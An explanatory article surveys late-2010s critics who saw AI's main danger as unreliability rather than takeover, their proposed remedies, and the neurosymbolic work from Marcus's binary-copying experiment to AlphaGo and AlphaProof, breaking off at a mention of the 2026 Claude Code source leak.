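# Remedies proposed by late-2010s critics of unreliable AI

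## Who the critics were and what they thought was wrong

In the second half of the 2010s, a loose group of computer scientists, psychologists and journalists argued that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) was its incompetence. The AI programs of the time made errors that no person would make, but companies and governments were handing them decisions about parole, hiring and driving. These critics had little patience with the better-known fear that a machine smarter than its makers would one day seize control. They wrote mostly for general readers. Between them, they proposed combining different kinds of AI in one system, building common sense into machines, keeping people in charge of decisions, introducing engineering standards and regulation, teaching the public how AI works, and keeping computers out of some jobs.

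### The critics and their books

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published first. He worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program works out how to do a task from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. *The Master Algorithm* (2015), his mostly enthusiastic book about the field, sorted it into five schools and looked forward to a single algorithm that would unite them. Domingos counts among the critics because of a remark from April 2015 that the trouble with machines was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His department, UW CSE, repeated the remark in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, and Kwang (2018) opened a profile of him with a version of it.

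Meredith Broussard developed software at AT&T Bell Labs before she turned to journalism, which she taught at New York University. In *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), she attacked what she called technochauvinism. She defined it in the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’* as the bias "that says the technological solution is always better than every other solution". Her counterexample was the board book, which never runs out of power and suits small children, who cannot work a mouse.

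Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, first published *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019) as a New York Times essay on 5 November 2018. She followed it with a book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had founded two AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who specialises in commonsense reasoning, published *Rebooting AI* the same year. Also in 2019, the scientist and humorist Janelle Shane published *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a collection of absurd outputs from small AI programs. She argued, much as Domingos had, that the danger was AI that is not smart enough.

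Three more writers agreed with these critics on particular remedies. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, wanted outsiders to audit the scoring formulas she described in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Hannah Fry, also a mathematician, argued in *Hello World* (2018) for algorithms whose decisions people can contest. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed rules for AI systems and had his institute research machine common sense.

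The critics were never a single camp. Davis reviewed Domingos's book for SIAM News in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He praised the chapters that explain the methods but accused Domingos of hyping the field "as raucously as possible". He thought lay readers should have the book, but with a warning. He agreed with Domingos that computers would not develop goals of their own and exterminate people.

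### What deep learning does, and where it broke

Most of the failures these critics described came from deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom of the 2010s. Marcus (2018) explains the technique in *Deep Learning*. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The first layer takes in an input, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, and the units of the last layer stand for the possible answers, here 0 to 9. Developers show the network many digits labeled with the right answers, and a procedure called back-propagation adjusts the connections so that the network produces the right output more often. The trained network maps inputs to outputs. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers between the first and last.

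Symbolic AI, the older approach, works on explicit symbols such as rules, logic or search trees. Given "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human", a symbolic program deduces that Socrates is mortal, and the deduction still holds if another name replaces Socrates. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, September 2018), Domingos wrote that deep learning was good at vision and speech but poor at commonsense knowledge and reasoning, while symbolic methods had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

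The critics thought a network was weakest on cases outside its training distribution, the range of cases it had learned from. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) reports on an October 2018 workshop of thirty researchers and explains that much of the theory of machine learning assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. A low error rate in testing is then good evidence of a low error rate in use, but it is much weaker evidence if the cases met in use come from a different distribution. Marcus made the same point by distinguishing interpolation, which means finding answers between known examples, from extrapolation, which means going beyond them. He had been pressing it since the 1990s, when he found that a network could learn a simple copying rule and still fail to apply it to unfamiliar numbers.

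Mitchell's essay gives the example of Google Translate, which translated "I put the pig in the pen" into French using *stylo*, the word for a writing instrument. People understand which pen is meant without having to think about it, because they know roughly how big pigs and pens are and what farmers do with them. The program lacked this knowledge and had only patterns in translated text to work from. Mitchell also cites an experiment with vision programs that could label the objects in a picture of a living room. When the experimenters pasted a small elephant into the corner, the programs began to mislabel other objects that had not changed.

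Marcus cites tests that Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran on SQuAD, a reading exercise in which a program must highlight the words in a passage that answer a question. One program correctly named John Elway as the winning quarterback of a particular Super Bowl, but got the answer wrong after Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence about a fictitious quarterback in a fictitious "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen models, such sentences cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

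These examples vary in strength as evidence. The pig example is one sentence in one translation program. The other two are experiments, but the experimenters looked for inputs that would break the programs, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use. All three concern systems from 2018 or earlier. They show that those systems failed in ways that people do not, but even then the cause was unsettled. Mitchell wrote in the workshop report that researchers were still debating whether more data or more layers would fix the problem, or whether something more fundamental was missing. The workshop's participants agreed that AI lacked humanlike understanding, but also that "understanding" was an ill-defined term, which makes a diagnosis based on it hard to test.

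### Three diagnoses

Domingos's remark about stupid computers combines a complaint about the machines with one about the people who have let them run things. The critics constantly mixed complaints like these, often within a paragraph. They were making three separate claims, one about the technology, one about trust and one about institutions.

All the main critics held some form of the technical diagnosis that the systems lack understanding and fail on unfamiliar cases. Domingos told Zicari (2018), in *On Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning*, that a robot could learn to pick up a bottle in a hundred trials but would then have to start from scratch with a cup, while a three-year-old can pick up anything. Broussard said in New Humanist's *Q&A with journalist and software developer Meredith Broussard* (2018) that computers cannot use common sense.

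Although these critics sound alike, they disagreed widely about whether the fault could be fixed. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, reads Broussard as holding that machines will never have common sense or imagination. Marcus and Davis thought that AI had taken a wrong turn and that a different approach could succeed. Mitchell thought the challenge had been "vastly underestimated" and wanted the field to return to studying intelligence itself. Domingos, in ITIF's *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a podcast from a technology think tank, put his hopes in techniques that nobody had yet invented. If Broussard is right, spending money on better architectures will not give machines common sense, and the remaining remedies are those that govern how people use them.

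Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. An example in Marcus's paper shows how it starts. DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory, had trained a network to play the brick-breaking video game Breakout. According to the caption of a popular video, the system "realizes" after 240 minutes that tunnelling through the wall is the best technique. Marcus objected that it had no idea what a tunnel or a wall was. A more advanced successor failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen, changes that anyone who believed the caption would have expected it to handle.

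Mitchell's main charge was overtrust. She wrote that the most dangerous thing about AI systems was that people would trust them too much and give them too much autonomy without being fully aware of their limitations. Domingos made a similar point in Scientific American, telling readers that their first duty would be not to become complacent about AI assistants that could mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. What Broussard calls technochauvinism is related to overtrust but sets in earlier, when someone buys a computer though paper would have done, before there is any output to trust. On her book's web page, Broussard argues that people are so eager to do everything digitally that they "have stopped demanding that our technology actually work".

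Marcus and Davis agreed that people are apt to trust AI too much, but they were also concerned about deliberate misuse and social bias. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* they said that their largest concern was that AI's potential benefits would go unrealised. They thought the public might be scared off by the dangers and discouraged by the failures, or researchers might stay fixed on the short-term successes of machine learning and never explore approaches that take longer to produce results. Mitchell could point to the same blunders, but she worried about too much AI being used.

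The institutional diagnosis was that hype, commercial pressure and weak rules put such systems into use too early. Broussard made this case most fully. She told the Los Angeles Times that the people who build these systems showed "total disdain for the rule of law" and that the industry had tried to regulate itself and failed. Heath (2021), in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, highlights the book's point that technology culture rewards supportive comments and shuns people who criticise, which encourages designers to ignore the problems in what they are making. Mitchell gave the institutions one sentence, on the "enormous pressure" that the race to commercialise AI put on researchers to produce systems that work well enough on narrow tasks. Marcus and Davis's complaint about short-term successes is also institutional, but it concerns what researchers choose to study more than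 what companies choose to release.

Domingos barely shared the institutional diagnosis. He worried about criminals and authoritarian governments misusing AI, and he thought a few companies had too much control over it. But he disagreed with Broussard about bias, the subject that concerned her most. He told ITIF that the idea that AI is inherently biased was greatly exaggerated, since a learning algorithm is only a complex formula, and *y = ax + b* has no prejudices about race or gender. That is true of the formula, but the values of *a* and *b* come from data, which can carry the results of old prejudice into new decisions. Marcus and Davis cite a recruitment program at Amazon that was "unshakably biased" against women applicants.

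Domingos's remedy for the problem in his famous remark was to make computers more competent. He said so in a public conversation at Data Driven NYC in October 2019, according to the organisers' notes, and also wanted AI to be less of a black box. He still held this view in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. By then the leading systems were large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Chace, in *Should AI research be paused?*, reports Domingos's view that one of them, GPT-4, was stupid, and that the solution was to make it smarter so that it would judge better who gets a loan and who goes to jail. Mitchell had quoted Domingos's famous remark in 2018 to support her warning about trust and autonomy. Her use of it suggests keeping AI out of some decisions, whereas his suggests improving AI and carrying on.

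### Which remedy answers which diagnosis

A remedy follows from a diagnosis if, assuming the diagnosis is correct, the remedy would remove the cause or limit the harm. Whether the diagnosis is correct and whether anyone followed the advice are separate questions.

How much greater competence would help depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is technical, greater competence removes the cause. If the problem is overtrust, there is a gap between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. A better system narrows that gap if people rely on it as much as before, but they may well rely on it more, in which case the gap could stay the same or even widen while the stakes rise. If the problem is institutional, a better program fails less often but doesn't change the incentives that led a company to release the last one too soon.

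Keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews, corrects or approves what a system does, has a similar difficulty. A reviewer can limit the harm from a machine that fails on odd cases by catching its failures. But if people are too ready to believe machines, the reviewer will be too, and may miss those failures.

Domingos wanted to combine all five schools of machine learning, including the neural and the symbolic. He expected people to set the machines' goals and check the results, and he wrote his book on the principle that "You can't control what you don't understand". He also told Zicari that some learning algorithms "can't be used" where someone must justify the decision, unless further processing produces an explanation. Broussard told The Verge (2018) that she was "most optimistic about human-in-the-loop systems" and that autonomous cars were not a great idea. She called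 for more regulation, and according to Aggarwal she also wanted journalists to investigate decision-making algorithms and ordinary readers to learn to challenge false claims about technology. Marcus and Davis wanted AI systems to have knowledge in symbolic form, some of it built in from the start, and to be engineered as carefully as bridges and toasters. They wanted government to enforce ethical norms on companies, and they wanted readers to be suspicious of very enthusiastic or very alarming media reports about AI.

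| Remedy | Domingos | Broussard | Mitchell | Marcus and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining neural and symbolic methods | Yes, with three other schools | – | – | Yes |
| Building in common sense | – | – | Yes, by way of research on human cognition | Yes, beginning with time, space and causality |
| Keeping a person in charge | Yes, to set goals and check results | Yes | – | – |
| Engineering standards and regulation | – | Yes, regulation and outside scrutiny | – | Yes, both |
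| Public understanding | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Restraint in deployment | Only where a decision needs a justification | Yes | – | – |

A dash indicates a lack of evidence, not opposition. The entries for Mitchell are based on her 2018 essay and the workshop report. Shane would have a mark for public understanding, since most of her book explains how AI goes wrong.

Several of the gaps in the table fit the critics' diagnoses. Broussard has no entries in the first two rows, which is consistent with her view that machines would never have common sense. Marcus and Davis have none in the last row, and a general call to hold AI back would have conflicted with their fear that its benefits would never arrive. Mitchell's column fits less well. She named overtrust as the greatest danger, but the remedy in her essay is a deeper investigation of human cognition, which addresses the technical diagnosis.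 Even if that research succeeded, it would take years, and people would meanwhile go on trusting the systems they already had.

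## Combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning

Marcus and Domingos both wanted AI systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, but they took different approaches. Marcus's argument developed from an experiment he ran in 1997 on a network small enough to work through by hand.

### An experiment with odd and even numbers

Marcus gave a neural network about the easiest task in arithmetic, which is to return the number it receives. This is the identity function, *f(x) = x*. He coded the numbers in binary, where the four digits stand for eights, fours, twos and units, so 6 is 0110 and 15 is 1111. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, on for 1 and off for 0, with a layer of "hidden" units in between. He trained it only on even numbers, then tested it on both odd and even numbers.

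The network copied even numbers correctly, Marcus reported, including some it had not met in training. It failed on every odd number. Given 15, it answered 14. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set a network's typical answers beside the ones people give:

| Input | Person's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (3) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (9) | 1001 | 1000 |
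| 1111 (15) | 1111 | 1110 |

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network had never met a units digit of 1. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, traced the failure to the equations of back-propagation. After each example, the procedure changes the strength *w* of a connection by

$$\Delta w = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot a$$

where *a* is the activation of the unit the connection comes from, *δ* is the error signal at the unit it leads to, and *η* is a small constant. The units input is off in every training example, so *a* is 0, the change is 0, and its connections keep whatever strengths they started with.

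At the output end of the network, each unit's error signal depends on its own target. The output for the units bit has a target of 0 in every training example, so back-propagation trains it to stay off whatever the input. The other three outputs learn to copy their inputs. They share hidden units with the fourth, but each output has to learn separately how to use those hidden units, so what the three learn does not transfer to the fourth. When the network is given 15, the units input comes on for the first time, but its signal passes through untrained connections to an output that has been trained to stay off, so the network produces 1110, or 14.

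Adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did training the network on the units digit beforehand. In one variation, Marcus trained a network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning 1110 into 0001, for example, and then to copy the even ones. It still could not copy 15 (1111). He did not think the algorithm was at fault. No number in the copying examples ends in 1, so the examples fit "copy three digits and write 0" as well as they fit "copy all four digits", which is the rule people infer.

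A rule over a variable has no such gap. A program with the line *output = x* returns the value of *x*, whether or not anyone has tried that value before. The matching circuit in a computer links each input bit to its own output bit, so it copies the units digit just as it copies the rest. Marcus names four ingredients of such rules: variables, instances, bindings and operations. Here *x* is the variable, 15 is an instance, the binding temporarily ties *x* to 15, and copying is the operation. He calls this system symbol manipulation.

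The argument also needs evidence that people generalise in this way, since a network that fails where people fail would be no worse than they are. Marcus and his colleagues tested this in infants. They played seven-month-olds two minutes of "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as ABB (*la ta ta*), and then new sentences made entirely of unfamiliar syllables. The infants attended longer to sentences that broke the pattern, which suggests that they had learned the pattern as well as the sounds.

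### From the experiment to the hybrid

Marcus regarded many of deep learning's failures, including the fooled question-answering programs, as extensions of the error with 15. If networks fail outside their training distribution and operations over variables do not, a machine that will meet unfamiliar cases should have such operations. But *output = x* works only because a programmer wrote it. Rules of this kind do not learn from data, which networks are good at, so Marcus wanted to combine the two.

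Gary Marcus's 2018 paper on deep learning made the proposal in general terms. He wanted to keep the technique but treat it "as one tool among many, a power screwdriver" in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. Networks would handle perception, where data are plentiful, and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction. He conceded that symbolic systems had often been brittle on their own, but pointed out that most of them were built when far less data and computing power were available.

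*The Next Decade in AI* turned this into a four-part research programme aimed at "robust" AI, which can apply its knowledge across a wide range of problems as dependably as an ordinary adult. Marcus called for the hybrid architecture, a large store of abstract and often causal knowledge, methods for reasoning with that knowledge, and "cognitive models", meaning internal records of what is where and what has changed. He gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a prompt saying that he had dropped his clothes at the dry cleaners and had yet to pick them up, and asking where they were. GPT-2 continued the text with "at my mom's house." In the kind of system Marcus wanted, a network might read the prompt, a cognitive model would record that the clothes were at the cleaners, stored knowledge would supply the fact that clothes stay put until someone moves them, and a reasoning step would produce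 the answer.

He did not claim that a hybrid would be enough. Saying that the right design is some kind of hybrid, he wrote, is a bit like saying that a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language, which is true, but most programs written in such a language are not browsers.

Marcus's case for hybrids faced strong opposition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that European investment in them would be a "huge mistake", and compared them to gasoline engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus answered the objection that brains do not use symbols by saying that nobody had shown this, and that AI need not copy the brain anyway, since computers have chips for decimal arithmetic that people lack. He answered the claim that hybrids do not work or do not scale by citing Google Search, which combines neural networks with a large symbolic database of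 facts. But he admitted that he knew of no detailed public account of what each component contributes, so the search engine's success is weak evidence for the value of the symbolic part.

### Domingos's route

Domingos had been joining different kinds of AI for longer, and the first thing he joined to logic was probability. In 2006 Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks*, attached a number to each formula in a set of logical statements. In ordinary logic, "smoking causes cancer" is false as soon as one smoker stays healthy. In a Markov logic network, a world that breaks the formula is less probable but still possible. The probability of a world *x* is

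$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where *w* is the weight of a formula, *n* is the number of cases in which the formula holds in that world, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Richardson and Domingos gave the smoking formula a weight of 1.5. Suppose it is the only formula and Anna is the only person. The world in which she smokes and stays healthy breaks the formula and scores 1. The other three possible worlds satisfy it, and each scores *e* to the power 1.5, about 4.5. If Anna smokes, the probability that she has cancer is therefore 4.5 divided by 5.5, or about 82%, where strict logic would make it certain.

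Markov logic networks grow quickly because the method creates one variable for each way of filling in each relation with names. For a thousand people, "*x* and *y* are friends" gives a million variables, and "friends of friends are friends" gives a billion cases to weigh. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so Richardson and Domingos approximated the answers by sampling only the part of the network that a question required. Nearly twenty years later, Domingos wrote in *Tensor Logic* (2025) that the computation needed for inference still hindered Markov logic. A Markov logic network also contains no neural network, so it is not neurosymbolic in the usual sense, although it addresses the same complaint about the brittleness of pure logic.

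Tensor logic, the subject of the 2025 paper, does bring in neural networks. Domingos thought that systems which bolt symbolic modules onto neural ones often end up with "the shortcomings of both", and he wanted a single programming language in which the two would be the same thing. His starting point is that a logical rule can be rewritten as a multiplication of tables. Take the rule that *x* is the aunt of *z* if *x* is the sister of some *y* who is a parent of *z*. Put the sisters in a table *S* and the parents in a table *P*, with a 1 where the relation holds and a 0 where it does not. Then

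$$A_{xz} = H\Big(\sum_y S_{xy}\,P_{yz}\Big)$$

where *H* turns any number above zero into 1. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cat's parent, the term for Bob is 1 × 1, the sum is above zero, and Ann is Cat's aunt. A layer of a neural network also multiplies numbers in pairs, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. The difference, according to Domingos, is only in the type of number, since logic uses 0 and 1 and networks use decimals. The same notation therefore covers both, and a program in it can learn by gradient methods.

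An early test supports the mathematics more than the practical promise. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) confirmed that rules and tables match exactly for a chain of relations such as ancestry. It then applied the method to FB15k-237, a standard database of facts from which the program must fill in missing ones. The method scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right answer first and 0.33 means always ranking it third. It scored 0.33 on questions that required chaining facts together because the training data left out the direct link, which is evidence that the chaining works. The best existing methods did better on the database, and the test covered only a simple family of logical rules.

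### Four ways to join the parts

The field has not settled on the single language Domingos wanted. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), a survey by Marcus and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle, describes the field as a "broad church" with no common framework. The rest of this section mostly covers four of its designs, which differ in which part is in control and how far an error in the network can spread.

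In a guided search, a symbolic program generates the possible steps and a neural network helps select which to try. A puzzle that takes twenty moves to solve, with three choices at each move, has about 3.5 billion possible sequences. A network that can reliably rule out one of the three choices at each move reduces that to about a million. If it rules out the wrong one, the program may miss the solution, but it will never make an illegal move, because the symbolic program contains the rules of the puzzle.

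In a system called Logic-LM, a language model translates ordinary text into logical formulas, and a separate solver works out what follows. From "only doctors sit on the committee" and "Ann is not a doctor", the model would write two formulas, and the solver would conclude that Ann is not on the committee. The solver's deductions are dependable, but the translation might not be. If the model writes "all doctors sit on the committee" instead, the solver will conclude that any given doctor is a member, and checking its deductions won't reveal the mistake.

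Other designs use logic only during training. Developers train a network to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how wrong it is, and they can add a penalty for answers that break a rule. Suppose an image must have exactly one of three labels, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If each is treated as a separate yes-or-no guess, the chance of getting exactly one label is 24%. If the second probability drops to 0.1, the chance rises to 75%. A penalty known as a semantic loss, equal to minus the logarithm of that chance, falls from 1.44 to 0.29, so training pushes the network towards answers that obey the rule. But the rule is no longer applied after training, and Belle and Marcus warn that the finished network may still break it.

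DeepProbLog keeps the rules in place by putting the network inside a logic program. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. The network outputs probabilities for each image, perhaps 0.8 that one is a 1 and 0.9 that the other is a 2. An ordinary rule for addition then gives a probability of 0.72 that the total is 3. If the pair is labeled only with its total, the program can work backwards through the rule to train the network to recognize the digits better, without having to learn addition itself. Of the four, this seems closest to what Marcus's experiment suggests is needed, because addition is an operation over variables and holds for pairs of digits that weren't in the training data.

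### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The most famous guided search was already running when Marcus made his proposal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In outline, it chose a move as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program used the rules of Go to list the legal moves and began to build a tree of moves and replies.
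2. A neural network estimated which moves a strong player would consider, and the search followed the promising branches.
3. On reaching a position that was not yet in the tree, the program estimated the chance of winning from there. It gave equal weight to a second network's estimate and to the result of a fast simulated game played from that position to the end.
4. It passed that estimate back up the branch and updated the average for every move along the way.
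5. After many thousands of repetitions, it played the move that the search had visited most.

The networks in AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, learned only by playing against themselves. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to match the search's results improves its predictions, which improves the next search. AlphaZero mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

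DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate, "without human knowledge". Marcus (2018) disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, calling AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero "a deeply structured hybrid". The networks had learned, but DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. For Go, they had also built in the fact that a position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, which they removed for chess because it is false there. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had no tree search or game rules, and Marcus inferred that some of AlphaGo's superiority came from the additional structure. He was assuming that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, and had no published test to cite. By 2020 he had a more direct argument, which was that AlphaGo's networks play worse without the search.

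A hybrid, AlphaGo, had already produced one of the most celebrated results in AI before Marcus asked for more of them. But the same paper also weakens the example. A person who knows Go can play on a board of a different size, whereas Marcus noted that AlphaGo and its successors would need retraining from scratch. Hybrids were supposed to prevent this kind of failure on unfamiliar cases. The search can handle any sequence of legal moves because the rules cover them all, but the networks that judge positions are still tied to what they trained on, which limits how far the whole system can generalize.

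### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Marcus called AlphaGo a "hybrid", but Google DeepMind itself described AlphaGeometry, which appeared in January 2024, as "neuro-symbolic". The program proves geometry theorems by alternating between a language model and a deduction engine, a symbolic program that applies the rules of geometry to known facts and lists everything that follows.

Many geometry problems need a line or point that is not in the original drawing, and no rule specifies which one to add. For example, the task might be to prove that a triangle *ABC* with equal sides *AB* and *AC* also has equal angles at *B* and *C*. If the engine runs out of deductions, the language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The engine can then compare triangles *ABD* and *ACD*. Their three sides match, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. If the engine gets stuck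 again, the model proposes something else. A useless suggestion wastes time but cannot put a false step into the proof.

AlphaProof covers algebra and number theory as well. It writes proofs in Lean, a proof checker in which each step is a line of code that the computer can verify. To show that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, the model might generate a step that treats odd and even *n* separately. Lean checks that this step is valid and returns two smaller goals, and the search continues until no goals are left. The model is then trained further on the proofs it finds, as AlphaZero was on its own games.

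AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in that year's Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had.

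These results fit Marcus's proposal better than AlphaGo does. A network that is often wrong produced proofs that were certain to be valid, because a symbolic program checked every step. But people had been able to write down the complete rules of Go, geometric deduction and Lean's logic in advance, which nobody has done for dry cleaning. Marcus used this distinction in 2020 against Rich Sutton's argument that general methods and more computation always win in the end. He objected that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended domains such as games, while common sense is open-ended. The objection applies equally to AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof.

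### Does the experiment call for symbols?

The identity experiment supports the claim that a standard network with a separate unit for each digit, trained by back-propagation, will not extend copying to a digit that was never switched on in training. Marcus derived this from the equations, and others have generalised it. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) studied rules that depend on whether two parts of an input are the same. They proved that certain learning algorithms cannot extend such a rule to new inputs unless they are trained on virtually every possible input.

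The experiment does not establish the other claim, that a machine needs explicit symbols to do better. Marcus's own chapter contains a counterexample, a network that represents the entire number with a single unit, whose activation can be 6, 15 or any other number. This network has only one connection to learn, and once that connection has a strength of 1, it copies every number, including odd ones. Marcus accepted this and argued that such a network implements a rule over a variable, and that it is too simple for most of what people do with rules.

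Jeff Mitchell of University College London, with Minervini and colleagues, presented a more awkward set of counterexamples in *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018). They trained networks to copy the even numbers from 0 to 30, written in binary, and tested them on the odd ones. A plain network failed, with an average error of 0.99, while four altered networks succeeded, with errors below 0.0001. Some of the alterations were tricks that would work on little else, such as coding 1 as 0 and 0 as 1 so that the units digit is always on in training. But one used convolution, the standard technique in image recognition, which applies the same small set of connections at every position, so whatever the network learns about the eights digit also applies to the units digit. This network can handle numbers of any length, although it contains no symbols or variables.

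Similar changes help with language. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, but a network that Jeff Mitchell and colleagues tested did not reliably learn this. Its accuracy on contradictions fell from 86% to 78% when they swapped the two sentences. They then rebuilt the network so that the order could not affect whether it judged two sentences contradictory, and its accuracy stayed at about 85% in both orders.

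Other experiments gave similar results. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) found that larger hidden layers made no difference to whether networks learned to recognise identical inputs, while adding units that compare the inputs led to almost perfect results. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), the outcome depended on how the input was coded. A network with a separate unit for each item could not extend the rule to new items, but one that spread each item over several units partly could. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) suggests that people find Marcus's task so easy because they see at once that each place in the input corresponds to the same place in the output, which a plain network has no information about.

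All the successful networks have some built-in assumption about which things to treat alike. This is a good part of what Marcus wanted, and Jeff Mitchell's group cited him in recommending background knowledge as a source of such structure, but he concluded more than this. He argued that convolution solves one class of problems, where something changes position, and that "the solution is not general". He was right, and an engineer who has to find a new assumption for every new kind of problem may well prefer variables, which cover all of them. That makes variables more convenient and more broadly useful, but it does not show that networks without explicit symbols are bound to fail.

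### The reply from LeCun and Browning

A different reply is that nobody needs to build in symbol manipulation, because a network can learn it. Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this case in 2022 with the philosopher Jacob Browning in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but disagreed about where the ability comes from. In their view, people acquired symbols late, as a cultural tool for working together, and each child learns to use them much as it learns long multiplication. A network could do the same by training on examples of people using words and numbers.

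Browning and LeCun also had practical objections to hybrids. Networks learn by small adjustments, which a module that works with all-or-nothing symbols does not allow. Forcing all reasoning through such a module would create a bottleneck and might lose the unexpected solutions that networks find. They added that researchers had been working on hybrids since the 1980s, often with much worse results than neural networks alone. Critics had also announced the limits of neural networks several times before, and each supposed limit had been overcome. The language models of 2022 could already do some arithmetic and logic, though Browning and LeCun admitted that the models were unreliable. DALL-E, an image generator, tended to draw a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness.

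In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus called Browning and LeCun's essay a "monumental concession" because LeCun and his allies had spent years saying that symbols were unnecessary. Marcus wrote that he had never denied that a machine might learn to manipulate symbols, but thought it unlikely without something built in to make the learning possible. He also complained that Browning and LeCun had ignored his evidence from infants, who seem to handle abstract patterns long before anyone teaches them arithmetic. He added that overcoming past hurdles does not guarantee overcoming the next one. He also argued that a system that learns to use symbols is still a hybrid, because how it comes to use them is a separate question from whether it does.

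That last move protects Marcus's thesis but makes the remedy vaguer. In 2018 the advice was to build symbolic machinery and connect it to a network. If a plain network that learns symbol manipulation from its training also counts as a hybrid, someone who ignored the advice and just trained a larger network might end up with one anyway. Marcus had anticipated this in 2020. He wrote that if a successful network turned out to have parts that correspond to variables, bindings and operations, that would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, and if it had none, symbols would have lost. The test is fair in principle, but it requires researchers to work out what is happening inside a very large network, which he expected to be about as hard as understanding the brain.

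Much of the disagreement was therefore about what language models would be able to do. Marcus's main example in 2022 was Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics, which still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers and scored 50% on a difficult high-school exam. Later models did far better on both tasks. The dispute then shifted to whether they had improved by learning to manipulate symbols or because developers had connected them to ordinary software that does it for them.

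## Do today's AI systems count as the hybrids the critics asked for?

Marcus is certain that the attached software deserves much of the credit. He thinks that when AI companies gave their language models programs that run code, they adopted the remedy he had recommended for decades, mostly without admitting it.

### Marcus claims victory

The simplest such program is a code interpreter, which runs code that a language model has written. A model working alone has to predict the digits of the answer to a long multiplication, but with an interpreter it can write one line of Python code and report the result. The interpreter performs the multiplication as an operation over variables. Belle and Marcus count OpenAI's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic. They also count a link between ChatGPT and the calculating service Wolfram Alpha, which turned a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo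 into a formal lookup.

The first results were mixed. Marcus and Davis complained in 2023 that language models lacked the common sense to turn word problems into calculations and did not seem to use the tools reliably. But by 2025, Marcus was arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had proved him right, because they did better when they could run code. He blamed "closed-minded egotists" in machine learning for holding neurosymbolic AI back.

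He made his boldest claim after a packaging mistake at Anthropic made the source code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, public on 31 March 2026. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands and edit files on a programmer's behalf. The leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, according to Fortune (2026). Outside developers had already reverse-engineered parts of the program, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) noted, but the leak let anyone read the original.

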